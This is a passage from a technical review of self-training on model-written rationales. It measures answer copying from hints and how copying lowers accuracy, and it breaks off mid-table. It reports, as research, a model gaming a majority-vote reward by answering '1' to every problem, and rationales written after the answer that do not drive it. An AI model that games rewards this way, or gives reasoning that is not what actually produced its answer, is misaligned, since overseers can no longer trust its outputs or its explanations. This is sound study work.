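If $s$ and $k$ stay constant and $t$ is no greater than 1, the copied share settles at

$$c^*=\frac{s\,k}{1-(1-s)\,t}$$

Suppose half of all hinted rationales are copied. If 40% of the rationales in the first round are hinted, the copied share is 20%. In every later round, 10% are hinted. If the habit passes on completely ($t=1$), the copied share rises to 23% in the second round and approaches 50% over time. If it passes on at half strength ($t=0.5$), the share falls to 14% in the second round and settles at about 9%.

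Lee and colleagues trained for only one round, but their results allow a rough guess at $t$. Their answer-conditioned training texts stated the answer early 20.8 percentage points more often than the answer-blind ones. The models trained on each set then wrote new solutions without seeing any answers. On problems that all the compared models solved, the gap was 9.4 points, which puts $t$ at a little under a half. It could be well below that, because the gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when "early" means within a fixed number of characters.

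The answer filter may also discourage the model from stating its answer early once the hint is gone, because an early guess without a hint is often wrong and the filter then removes it. The model trained on answer-conditioned texts stated its answer early in 74.2% of its wrong attempts, compared with 44.7% of its correct ones, though harder problems may explain part of this difference.

STaR's before-and-after comparison also suggests improvement, although it comes from the loop without hints. After training, only one of the 50 rationales went straight from the question to the answer, down from 13. Twenty crowdworkers tended to rank the trained model's rationales above the earlier ones. However, an extra sentence doesn't always explain the answer. For example, to explain why debauched celebrations often led to drunkenness, the trained model wrote that alcohol is a depressant.

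This is only weak evidence that copying shrinks or levels off. It comes from two very different models, and neither comparison followed hinted rationales through several rounds.

### What repeated self-training has done

No study found so far counts copied rationales round by round. Zhang (2026) comes closest in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K for five rounds. Each round continued from the previous round's model, and no prompt contained a hint. Zhang reports test accuracy in percent.

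| Solutions kept for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per problem at random, right or wrong | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| All with the correct answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Correct answer and steps that pass a check | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

Zhang describes the first row as a collapse. The answer filter's accuracy fell by 0.8 points from its peak, or about eleven test problems. That drop is too small to call a collapse, since repeated evaluations of the same model varied by one to two points.

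The step check recomputes the arithmetic and looks for contradictory or impossible values, such as a negative number of people. At the start, about 66% of the solutions with correct answers passed it. The answer filter raised accuracy without making the steps more reliable, since this share stayed flat or drifted down. The share rose when training used only solutions that passed the check.

This is still not a copy rate, because a solution that states the answer without showing any calculation passes the arithmetic check. The model had only 2,048 tokens for each test answer, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, started at 45.5%. Lee and colleagues measured 96.0% for the closely related Qwen3-4B when it had 32,768 tokens. Some of the gains in Zhang's experiment may therefore come from learning to finish within the token limit.

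Training without any filter can also improve a model. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all its own responses, right or wrong, and used the updated model to write the next batch. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 22.7% to 39.5% with one attempt per problem. A model trained on fresh responses from the unchanged original model ended about 20 points lower. The method sampled at a low temperature at first and made small updates, which may explain why it avoided the decline in Zhang's experiment. However, only two of the nine starting models had a clear gain on the study's overall measure.

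In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) use "model collapse" to mean overconfidence. They argue that a model trained only on its successes loses the ability to tell when it might be wrong. To test this, they asked models whether their own answers were correct and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. After three rounds of STaR, the average gap between the two grew from 0.093 to 0.273 for Qwen3-4B, but shrank from 0.196 to 0.179 for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for three Llama models. Repeated self-training can therefore lead to overconfidence, but does not do so consistently.

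### One answer for every question

The word "collapse" does fit an experiment that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues describe in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its answer matched the most common one.

At first this worked about as well as training with the true answers, because the most common answer is often right. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 math problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few stray words or symbols and a boxed 1.

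This strategy maximizes that reward because if all 32 solutions answer 1, they all agree with the majority and earn full reward, whatever the problem. If the reward were based on true answers, the same strategy would succeed only on problems whose answer is 1. In the comparison run that used true answers, accuracy kept improving.

Answer copying differs from a collapse to one template answer. A copied answer is correct and changes from question to question, so it passes a check against the true answer, which doesn't examine the faulty reasoning. A collapse is easy to spot on a small set of labelled problems, but copying may not be, because a model trained on copied rationales may still answer many of the problems correctly.

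The remedies differ too. Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training by using the original model's majority answers as fixed targets, so the model could no longer change its targets by changing its own answers. That would not help against copying from hints, because STaR's target answers are already fixed.

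## How copying is measured

Researchers measure copying indirectly because no program can determine from a rationale where its answer came from. They measure things that copying should change, such as how early the answer appears, how much supplied text the model repeats, or whether the final answer depends on the rationale. These measures can give conflicting results for the same text.

### Following a wrong hint

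To measure copying, a tester marks a wrong option as correct and counts how often the model picks it. The hint has to be wrong because a model that copies a correct hint gives the same answer as one that solves the problem. With a wrong hint, their answers usually differ. The tester also needs a baseline, since the model would sometimes pick that option without the hint.

Suppose a tester marks one wrong option as a hint in each of 100 questions. The model picks those options 8 times without the marks and 38 times with them. The hint-following rate is 38%, but the marks account for a net increase of 30 answers.

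STaR's training runs contain a rough version of this count. STaR gives hints only after wrong answers, so the four in ten hinted attempts that passed the filter on CommonsenseQA are also cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. However, those hints were correct, so in some cases the model may have switched because of an argument it found once it knew the answer.

The test measures only how a model responds to a hint in its prompt. A model trained on copied rationales could ignore wrong hints and still tend to assert answers early on new problems, which come without hints. Following a hint also isn't always a mistake, because a prompt that labels an option as correct gives the model some reason to choose it.

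The count also ignores the text. To find hint short-cutting, someone has to check whether the rationale supports a different answer.

### How early the answer appears

A model that already has the answer can state it before doing any work. Lee and colleagues call a rationale "answer-first" if the answer appears within the first 20% of its length. Let $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ be the point in rationale $c$ where the answer first appears, as a fraction of the whole. The answer-first rate of a collection $C$ is

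$$\mathrm{AFR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{pos}(c)<0.2]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three 1,000-word rationales first give the answer after 50, 190 and 700 words, the positions are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.70, and the rate is two in three.

They computed the rate for 935 problems, each with one correct answer-conditioned and one correct answer-blind rationale from Qwen3-8B. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of rationales and computed the rate again on the two fine-tuned models' solutions to MATH-500, with no answers in the prompts. All figures are percentages.

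| Text measured | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training rationales | 47.4 | 26.6 |
| Trained models' own solutions | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Same, only problems that all compared models solved | 45.2 | 35.8 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had a rate of 38.7% on MATH-500. Training on answer-blind rationales left the rate roughly unchanged, while training on answer-conditioned rationales raised it by 10 percentage points.

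In 41.9% of the answer-conditioned training rationales, the answer appears within the first 5% of the text, compared with 13.3% of the answer-blind ones. For a rationale of median length, 5% is about 900 characters, or a paragraph or two. Across eight models, this difference tracked how much answer-conditioned training reduced accuracy.

A model can copy the answer it was shown even if it states that answer last. Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt that showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first and state it only at the end. The answer-first rate fell to 36.0%. That drop may partly reflect real derivation and partly copied answers being stated later, and the rate doesn't distinguish the two.

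### Repeating a reference solution in code

In programming tasks, the answer is a whole program, so Lee and colleagues looked for verbatim fragments of the reference solution in the model's reasoning. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the reference solution contains `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`. A rationale echoes the reference if it includes this expression, but not if it only suggests sorting the distinct numbers and taking the second-to-last.

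The comparison covered 379 pairs of rationales for problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Every rationale led to code that passed the tests.

| Where the fragment appears | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 20% of the reasoning | 13.0% | 1.3% |
| Anywhere in the reasoning | 92.1% | 12.2% |

The answer-blind column shows how often a match occurs by chance. Short exercises have few natural solutions, so about one rationale in eight matched a reference that was not in the prompt. The match rate was 80 points higher when the prompt included the reference.

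Among the answer-conditioned rationales that echoed the supplied solution, only about one in seven did so in the first fifth of the reasoning. The answer-first idea therefore works much less well for code, where the model usually writes out the solution later.

Repeating the supplied answer doesn't prove that the model skipped the reasoning, because it may have worked out a method and then adopted the supplied wording. Exact matching also misses copies in which the model renames a variable. For example, `sorted(set(values))[-2]` is the same solution even if the supplied answer used a different name for `values`.

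### Overlap with the prompt

A more general measure counts shared sequences of words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, or of the tokens into which a model splits text. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, define the overlap of a text $y$ of length $m$ with a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_n(y\,\|\,x)=\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbf{1}\big[(y_i,\dots,y_{i+n-1})\in \mathcal{N}_n(x)\big]$$

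where $\mathcal{N}_n(x)$ is the set of all n-grams in the prompt. In other words, slide a window of $n$ words along the rationale and count how often its contents also occur in the prompt.

Take this prompt and rationale:

- **Prompt:** Tom has three red apples and two green pears
- **Rationale:** Tom has three red apples and two pears so five

The rationale has ten words and therefore eight 3-grams. Five of them occur in the prompt, from "Tom has three" to "apples and two". The other three are "and two pears", "two pears so" and "pears so five". The 3-gram overlap is 5/8, or 62.5%. The longest shared run has seven words, so the overlap is zero for $n=8$ and above.

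N-gram overlap measures how much of a rationale's wording is copied from the prompt, not whether its answer was copied. If the prompt also contains the hint "five" and another rationale is "It must be five", neither of that rationale's two 3-grams occurs in the prompt. Its overlap is therefore 0%, although it took its answer from the hint, while the rationale that added up the fruit scored 62.5%.

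Fang and colleagues studied prompt copying in its own right. They used GSM-Infinite, which hides the facts of an arithmetic word problem in a long text full of irrelevant numbers. With 8,000-token prompts, 3-gram overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Overlap rose with prompt length in all seven models tested. At 64,000 tokens, more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's 10-grams came from the prompt, which is hard to explain by chance.

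Harder problems might cause both more copying and more errors, so Fang and colleagues also grouped DeepSeek-V3.2's answers into seven levels by the number of calculation steps each problem required. The table shows percent accuracy by 10-gram overlap for four of these levels, with the number of answers in brackets. The last row pools all seven.

| Steps required | Overlap below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 and above |
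| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 62.5 (104) | 68.8 (372) | 6.2 (48) | 0 (4) |
| 15 | 57.9 (19) | 53.4 (58) | 25.0 (8) | 0 (2) |
| 18 | 50.0 (16) | 69.0 (58) | 12.5 (8) | 0 (5) |
| 20 | 52.4 (21) | 53.8 (52) | 16.7 (12) | 0 (2) |
| All seven levels | 55 (208) | 64 (721) | 11 (105) | 0 (16) |

Accuracy drops sharply above an overlap of 0.4 at every level, so the number of steps doesn't explain the pattern. But only 16 answers had an overlap of 0.6 or more, and the comparison can't show whether copying causes the errors or results from them. A model may start copying the prompt after its reasoning has gone wrong. Copying also uses up tokens, and for two of the Qwen models most high-overlap attempts ran out of them before finishing.

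Answers with a moderate overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 were right somewhat more often than those with less, presumably because the model has to restate the relevant facts. Fang and colleagues therefore divided the overlap with the relevant passages by the overlap with the rest of the prompt. For example, a rationale with an overlap of 0.3 with the relevant passages and 0.1 with the rest has a ratio of 3. Correct answers had higher ratios than incorrect ones for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for five of the six other models.

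A similar split could help measure answer copying. The measure would count only overlap with the hint or the reference solution, and the baseline would be rationales generated for the same problems without access to the answer. The code-echo measure already comes close to this.

Low overlap doesn't guarantee reasoning. In one task, models had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. The original Qwen model copied the list until it ran out of tokens, with 97.6% overlap. A version trained with an ordinary accuracy reward had 0% overlap, but it repeated a single word, "hldjac", until it also ran out of tokens.

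### Discounting rationales that give the answer away

Another approach measures how much a rationale helps a reader predict the model's answer. A rationale that only states the answer, such as "the answer is grocery cart", would score highly without explaining anything. Several measures are meant to correct for this, but all were designed for short explanations rather than today's long chains of thought.

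Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use a simulator, a second model that tries to predict the first model's answer. For each question, they record whether the simulator succeeds with the rationale and whether it succeeds without it. They then sort the rationales into two groups. A rationale "leaks" if the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone, without the question. The final score averages the gains in the two groups with equal weight:

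$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak. For these, the simulator correctly predicts 40 answers without the rationale and all 80 with it, a gain of 50 points. For the other 20, it correctly predicts 10 answers without the rationale and 11 with it, a gain of 5 points. The plain average gain is 41 points, and the adjusted score is 27.5.

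Hase and colleagues rightly don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good argument normally makes its conclusion clear. But their averaging only partly adjusts for leakage, because leaking rationales still supply half of the score, however little reasoning they contain. *RORA* (2024) objects that leakage in free-text rationales may be common enough to override the averaging. If 99 of 100 rationales leaked, the one remaining rationale would determine half of the score.

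*REV* (2022) compares each rationale with a vacuous one that only joins the question and answer into a statement. For the grapes question, that could be "Just before checking out, you put your grapes in a grocery cart." Write $B$ for this vacuous statement, $R$ for the rationale and $Y$ for the answer. The new information in $R$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R,B)$$

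Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when using a given family of predictor models. For a single question, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the answer. If the predictor assigns the answer a probability of 0.8 from $B$ alone and 0.95 from $B$ and $R$ together, the uncertainty falls from 0.32 to 0.07 bits, so the rationale adds 0.25 bits of information.

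This works only if $B$ leaves some uncertainty about the answer. A vacuous statement contains the answer, so a capable predictor may assign the answer a probability of 0.99 from that statement alone. Even an excellent rationale can then add at most 0.014 bits. *RORA* also raises this objection.

Its own solution divides the rationale into a part that leaks the answer and the rest. In "The answer is grocery cart, because a shopper is still carrying things at that point", the leaking part is everything before the comma. The method identifies such parts and trains the predictor to unlearn them, so that the score reflects the rest of the rationale. A calculation is harder to divide because the same step can both reveal the answer and complete the derivation, as "10 − 3 = 7" does in the problem about Samantha's last name.

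All these scores measure how useful the text is to a reader. A model could still pick its answer first and then write an informative explanation that played no part in the choice.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the rationale

Researchers test whether a model needs its full rationale by cutting the rationale short and making the model answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't need the missing text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR).

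For a rationale of $T$ tokens, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. Then

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else. The divergence is 0 if the final answer has the same probability in both distributions, and about 0.53 bits if its probability is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other.

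In a 100-token rationale that names the answer at token 10, the probability of that answer might be 0.1 before that token and 0.9 from then on. Nine prefixes then give a different probability from the full text, so CIR is 9 × 0.53/100, or about 0.05. If the rationale named the answer at token 80 instead, CIR would be about 0.42.

A low score therefore has at least two possible causes. The model may have settled on the answer before writing anything, or an unsupported statement near the start of the rationale may have determined it. Most of the rationale has no influence on the answer in either case, but in the second case the early statement does. A high score doesn't prove that the model derived the answer, since 79 tokens of filler followed by a copied answer would also score 0.42.

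Yu and colleagues pair CIR with a score for whether the written reasoning is enough for someone else. Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR, works like this:

1. A program deletes the stated answer from the rationale wherever it appears verbatim.
2. A verifier model, GPT-4o mini, answers from the question and the edited rationale together.
3. The verifier answers again from the edited rationale alone.
4. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

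"The answer is grocery cart" becomes "The answer is", which gives the verifier no information, so SR is almost certain to be 0. SR therefore suits bare assertions better than a test that leaves the answer in place. However, the verifier may fill in missing steps, so a high score doesn't mean the rationale is complete. A rationale can also score well by repeating the question, because the verifier then has the question in both cases. Yu and colleagues use a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question.

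Both scores were measured on Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded problems. The reward depended only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Accuracy gains did not reliably bring higher CIR (rank correlation 0.17, not statistically significant).

Yu and colleagues then checked CIR and SR by also training the model to answer directly, without rationales. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model trained with rationales scored about 5 points lower on average than the one trained without them. On the remaining tasks, it scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that low CIR and SR identify rationales the model doesn't need.

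A low CIR shows that the rationale had little influence on the answer, but it doesn't show where the answer came from, so it isn't evidence of copying from a hint. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, the model improved while its rationales shrank to vague plans, apparently because it had learned shortcuts that it didn't write down.

A different model can also read the rationale. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided rationales from stronger models into ten segments and gave weaker models increasingly long portions. In one condition, the weaker models had to answer immediately after reading each portion. For 94.5% of the AIME problems they eventually got right, their first correct answer came at or after the point where the rationale stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies more on knowledge, 64.4% of first correct answers came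 before that point. The weaker models often knew or could guess the answer, so a rationale may have little influence on such questions because the reader doesn't need it.

In another condition, the weaker model could continue the reasoning before answering. Cheng and colleagues found 494 AIME cases in which it failed on its own but succeeded with a partial rationale that had not yet stated the answer, so the reasoning helped even without an answer to copy. About half of these partial rationales showed how to start the problem, and about half gave intermediate results.

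This suggests another test for copying, which Cheng and colleagues did not run. If a model built its rationale around a hint, the text before the first mention of the answer should help another model less than the same amount of text written without seeing the answer.

### When an early answer is innocent

The answer-first rate is the easiest of these measures to apply to long rationales, but it depends heavily on the problems. Without a hint, Qwen3-8B's rate was 26.6% on the training problems of Lee and colleagues and 38.7% on MATH-500. That 12-point difference is more than half the 20.8-point difference between answer-conditioned and answer-blind training rationales. The most likely reason is that a model can solve an easy problem in a few lines and spend the rest of the text checking.

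Of the 935 answer-conditioned rationales in Lee and colleagues' paired data, 438 were answer-first. The answer-blind rationales were also answer-first for 48.9% of those 438 problems, compared with 6.0% of the other 497. So for about 214 of the 438 problems, the model stated the answer early even when it hadn't been shown the answer. The answer-first rate is useful for comparing two sets of rationales for the same problems, but an early answer in any one rationale is weak evidence that the answer was copied.

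Numbers can also match by accident. If a cook has 12 eggs, breaks 6 and buys 6 more, the final answer is 12, and a rationale that begins with "The cook starts with 12 eggs" contains that number in its first sentence. Lee and colleagues repeated their count with a stricter matching program, which agreed with the original on 98.9% of the answer-conditioned rationales. That rules out many technical errors, but it doesn't show that a matching number was used as the answer.

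A language model can instead judge where the answer first appears. For MMLU-Pro, Cheng and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash to find the first segment that explicitly stated the complete correct answer, excluding hints and partial conclusions. Its judgments agreed with a manual check in all 50 examples. For AIME, they still searched for the number, which can match unrelated numbers because AIME answers can be as small as 0 or 1.

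The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but the result for the training rationales hardly depends on it, because most of the early answers come within the first 5% of the rationale. With thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, the answer-first share of answer-conditioned rationales is 43.4%, 46.8% and 49.6%. (The middle figure is below 47.4% because its denominator includes eleven rationales that never state the answer.)

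Length is a more serious problem, because the answer's relative position depends on how much text follows it. On MATH-500, the model trained on answer-conditioned rationales wrote 17,882 characters on average, and the model trained on answer-blind ones wrote 13,884. If each wrote a solution of its average length and first stated the answer at character 3,000, the relative positions would be 0.17 and 0.22. Only the longer solution would count as answer-first, although both gave the answer after the same number of characters.

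A fixed window avoids this, and the difference in the training rationales remains large. The answer appears within the first 1,000 characters in 42.0% of answer-conditioned rationales and 12.2% of answer-blind ones. If anything, the relative measure understates the difference here, because the answer-conditioned rationales are usually shorter.

In the trained models' own solutions, by contrast, using a fixed window reduces the gap on problems that all compared models solved from 9.4 points to between 2.3 and 4.4. Two other training runs also gave positive gaps under the relative measure, so the direction looks reliable. But much of the apparent tendency to answer early may come from the models writing more after the answer.

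## What copying costs on new problems of the same kind

A model that learns to state its answers earlier does not necessarily solve fewer problems. Lee and colleagues ran the most careful test of this so far, with the paired Qwen3-8B rationales used for the answer-first rates above.

### The same problems with and without the answer

Qwen3-8B attempted each problem twice with each of two prompts. The answer-blind prompt was an ordinary request to solve the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. For each problem, Lee and colleagues kept the first rationale from each prompt that had a correct final answer, and they dropped the problem if either prompt produced no such rationale. This left the 935 pairs described earlier.

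They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The input was always the plain question, so the hint never appeared in training. Each copy trained on its data once, in batches of 48, for only about 20 updates.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over three training runs on problems not in the training data. The last column, the leakage penalty, is accuracy after answer-blind training minus accuracy after answer-conditioned training. Minerva is a set of university-level quantitative questions.

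| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Leakage penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Training on its own answer-blind rationales made no difference to that score, but training on the answer-conditioned ones reduced its number of correct answers by about a sixth. Every rationale in both sets had passed the answer filter.

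Copying reduced accuracy more on harder problems. The loss was 5% of the answer-blind model's accuracy on GSM8K, 17% on MATH-500, 21% on Minerva and 38% on AIME. Within MATH-500, the loss was 20.1 points on the 262 problems from the two hardest levels, which implies about 12 points on the other 238. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but the loss was 27 or 28 points in all three runs.

Matching the problems makes the comparison fair, but it excludes every problem the model failed to solve unaided. STaR uses hints on those problems, so the main experiment measures the harm from hints only on problems the model could solve without them.

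### Text length and unfinished solutions

The answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average than the answer-blind ones, so the model trained on them might have learned to stop reasoning too soon. Lee and colleagues checked this by cutting each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and training again. The resulting model scored 95.0%. The answer-conditioned model also wrote longer solutions to new problems than the answer-blind one, despite its shorter training texts.

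Some of its solutions never reached a usable answer. The test allowed 32,768 tokens per problem, and even at that limit its accuracy was about 16 points lower. On the problems that both models finished, the gap was between 7.3 and 9.5 points, depending on the training run. Roughly half of the lost accuracy therefore comes from wrong answers, and the rest from solutions that did not finish properly.

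### Removing the line that states the answer

To test whether early answers cause the damage, Lee and colleagues trained one model on the 438 answer-conditioned rationales that were answer-first and another on the remaining 497. They also trained two models on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems, in case the problems themselves made the difference. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 from one training run.

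| Problems used for training | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 438 with an early answer | 64.2 | 94.0 | 29.8 |
| 497 with a late answer | 86.2 | 94.8 | 8.6 |

The two answer-blind models differ by less than a point, so the choice of problems hardly matters. After subtracting that difference, training on early answers lowers the score by 21.2 points more than training on late ones. The average over three runs was 16.9 points. The model trained on early answers gave no readable answer to 15.4% of the test problems, compared with 1.6% for the one trained on late answers.

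Early and late rationales could still differ in other ways, so Lee and colleagues deleted only the line in which the answer first appears from each of the 438 early rationales. This line was typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the text. Training on the edited rationales raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap to the answer-blind model.

This is the best evidence that the early answer causes most of the harm. The model already knew the answer when it wrote the rest of the text, yet training on that text lowered the score by only about 5 points. Reasoning written backwards from an answer may therefore be fairly harmless once the early answer is removed, at least on problems that the model could solve anyway.

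The usual training objective may explain why a single line could matter so much. If the model gives the next training token a probability of $p$, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. A routine word with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while an announced answer with a probability of only 0.02 gets 0.98, about twenty times as much. The announced numbers differ from problem to problem, but the model learns from all of them to state a number before doing any work. On a new problem no hint supplies the number, so the model has to guess. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the high answer-first rate among the model's wrong attempts.

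### Other models and other teachers

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own rationales. In the table, "shift" is how much showing the answer raised the answer-first rate of the training rationales, in percentage points. The other columns give MATH-500 accuracy in percent and the penalty in points.

| Model | Shift | Untrained | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty |
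| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
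| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The shift and the penalty have a correlation of 0.96. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Models with higher untrained accuracy also tended to lose more, but the correlation is still 0.91 after controlling for that. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues predicted the penalty from the shift before they had the results. All four predictions were too low, by 0.2 to 5.4 points, but fell within the expected range of about 9 points either way.

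DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in the bottom row, lost 12 points from training on its own answer-blind rationales. Something other than copying had already damaged it, so that row is less informative about the effect of copying. Leaving this model out barely changes the correlation. Lee and colleagues excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest shift. Both of its trained versions scored below 5%, so its result can't be used to measure the penalty.

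The harm also occurs when one model writes the rationales and another learns from them. Qwen3-8B had a penalty of 14.8 points with rationales from Llama-Nemotron-8B and 10.2 points with rationales from GLM-Z1-9B. With the GLM rationales, cutting the answer-blind ones to the same length as the others lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.9%, so length may explain about 2 of the 10 points.

Results varied much more between runs when the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's rationales. Three training runs gave penalties of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points, and their average of 6.9 is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the data and not on the student, but this result only partly supports that conclusion. The same rationales gave Qwen3-8B a penalty more than twice as large, and Qwen3-1.7B lost about 30 points when trained on its own rationales.

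### Programming tasks

Lee and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of rationales from the 379 MBPP pairs, where the hint was a complete reference solution. They tested both copies on MBPP+, which has 378 short Python problems with stricter tests, and on HumanEval+, which has 164 problems from a different collection. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

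| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Leakage penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |

Copying lowered MBPP+ accuracy in every run, by 11.9, 5.3 and 11.3 points. The HumanEval+ difference is only 1.6 standard errors, which would be weak evidence by itself. Length again doesn't explain the loss, since shortening the answer-blind rationales to match left MBPP+ accuracy at about 71%.

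The cause is less clear than in mathematics. Most of the copied code appears late in the reasoning, so an early announcement can't explain most of this loss the way it does for mathematics, unless a few early copies do a lot of harm.

### A similar experiment with full solutions

No independent team appears to have repeated Lee and colleagues' experiment yet, and no published reply has turned up. The closest parallel is a paper from four months earlier, Kim, Luo and colleagues' *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). They trained one copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct responses that the model had written unaided. They trained a second copy on 800 correct responses written with a full solution in the prompt, including the long chain of thought behind it. Accuracy is in percent.

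| Test | Untrained | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |

As in Lee and colleagues' results, unaided responses did little harm and guided ones did a lot, although every training example had the correct answer. The 25-point loss on MATH-500 is far larger than the 7.3-point loss they found for the same model.

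However, the solution-guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, and no comparison matched them for length. Part of the loss may come from using very short texts to train a model that needs long reasoning.

Kim and colleagues blame the loss of expressed doubt. On a sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182.5 times per unaided response and 8.8 times per solution-guided response. The guided responses were shorter, but they also used these words less often for their length, about 5 times per 1,000 tokens compared with 14. A model trained on texts without expressed doubt may also stop checking its own work for mistakes.

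That is very unlikely to be the main cause in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because deleting one line undid most of the damage even though nearly all the surrounding text stayed in place. The two experiments may have found different ways that a visible answer makes a training text worse.

The prompts also differed. Lee and colleagues trace most of the harm to the request to reason towards the answer, rather than to showing the answer. Kim and colleagues' prompt did not include that request. It showed the solution and told the model to solve the original question correctly, but the responses were still harmful. A complete worked solution may lead a model to copy even when the prompt doesn't instruct it to.

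*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization* (2026) gives a reason such harm is easy to miss. Reasoning backwards from a visible answer makes the reasoning less reliable and less useful to others, including models that train on it, without necessarily making the response look worse or lowering its accuracy.

### Hints only for the problems the model failed

In the experiments above, every problem in one of the two training sets came with a hint, whereas STaR gives hints only after a failure. Lee and colleagues recreated STaR's setup by combining the correct answer-blind rationales with hinted rationales for the problems the model had failed. They compared training on this combined set with training on the answer-blind rationales alone. All figures are percentages, except the cost, which is in percentage points.

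| Model | Hinted share of the training set | Untrained | Answer-blind only | With hinted rationales added | Cost of hints |
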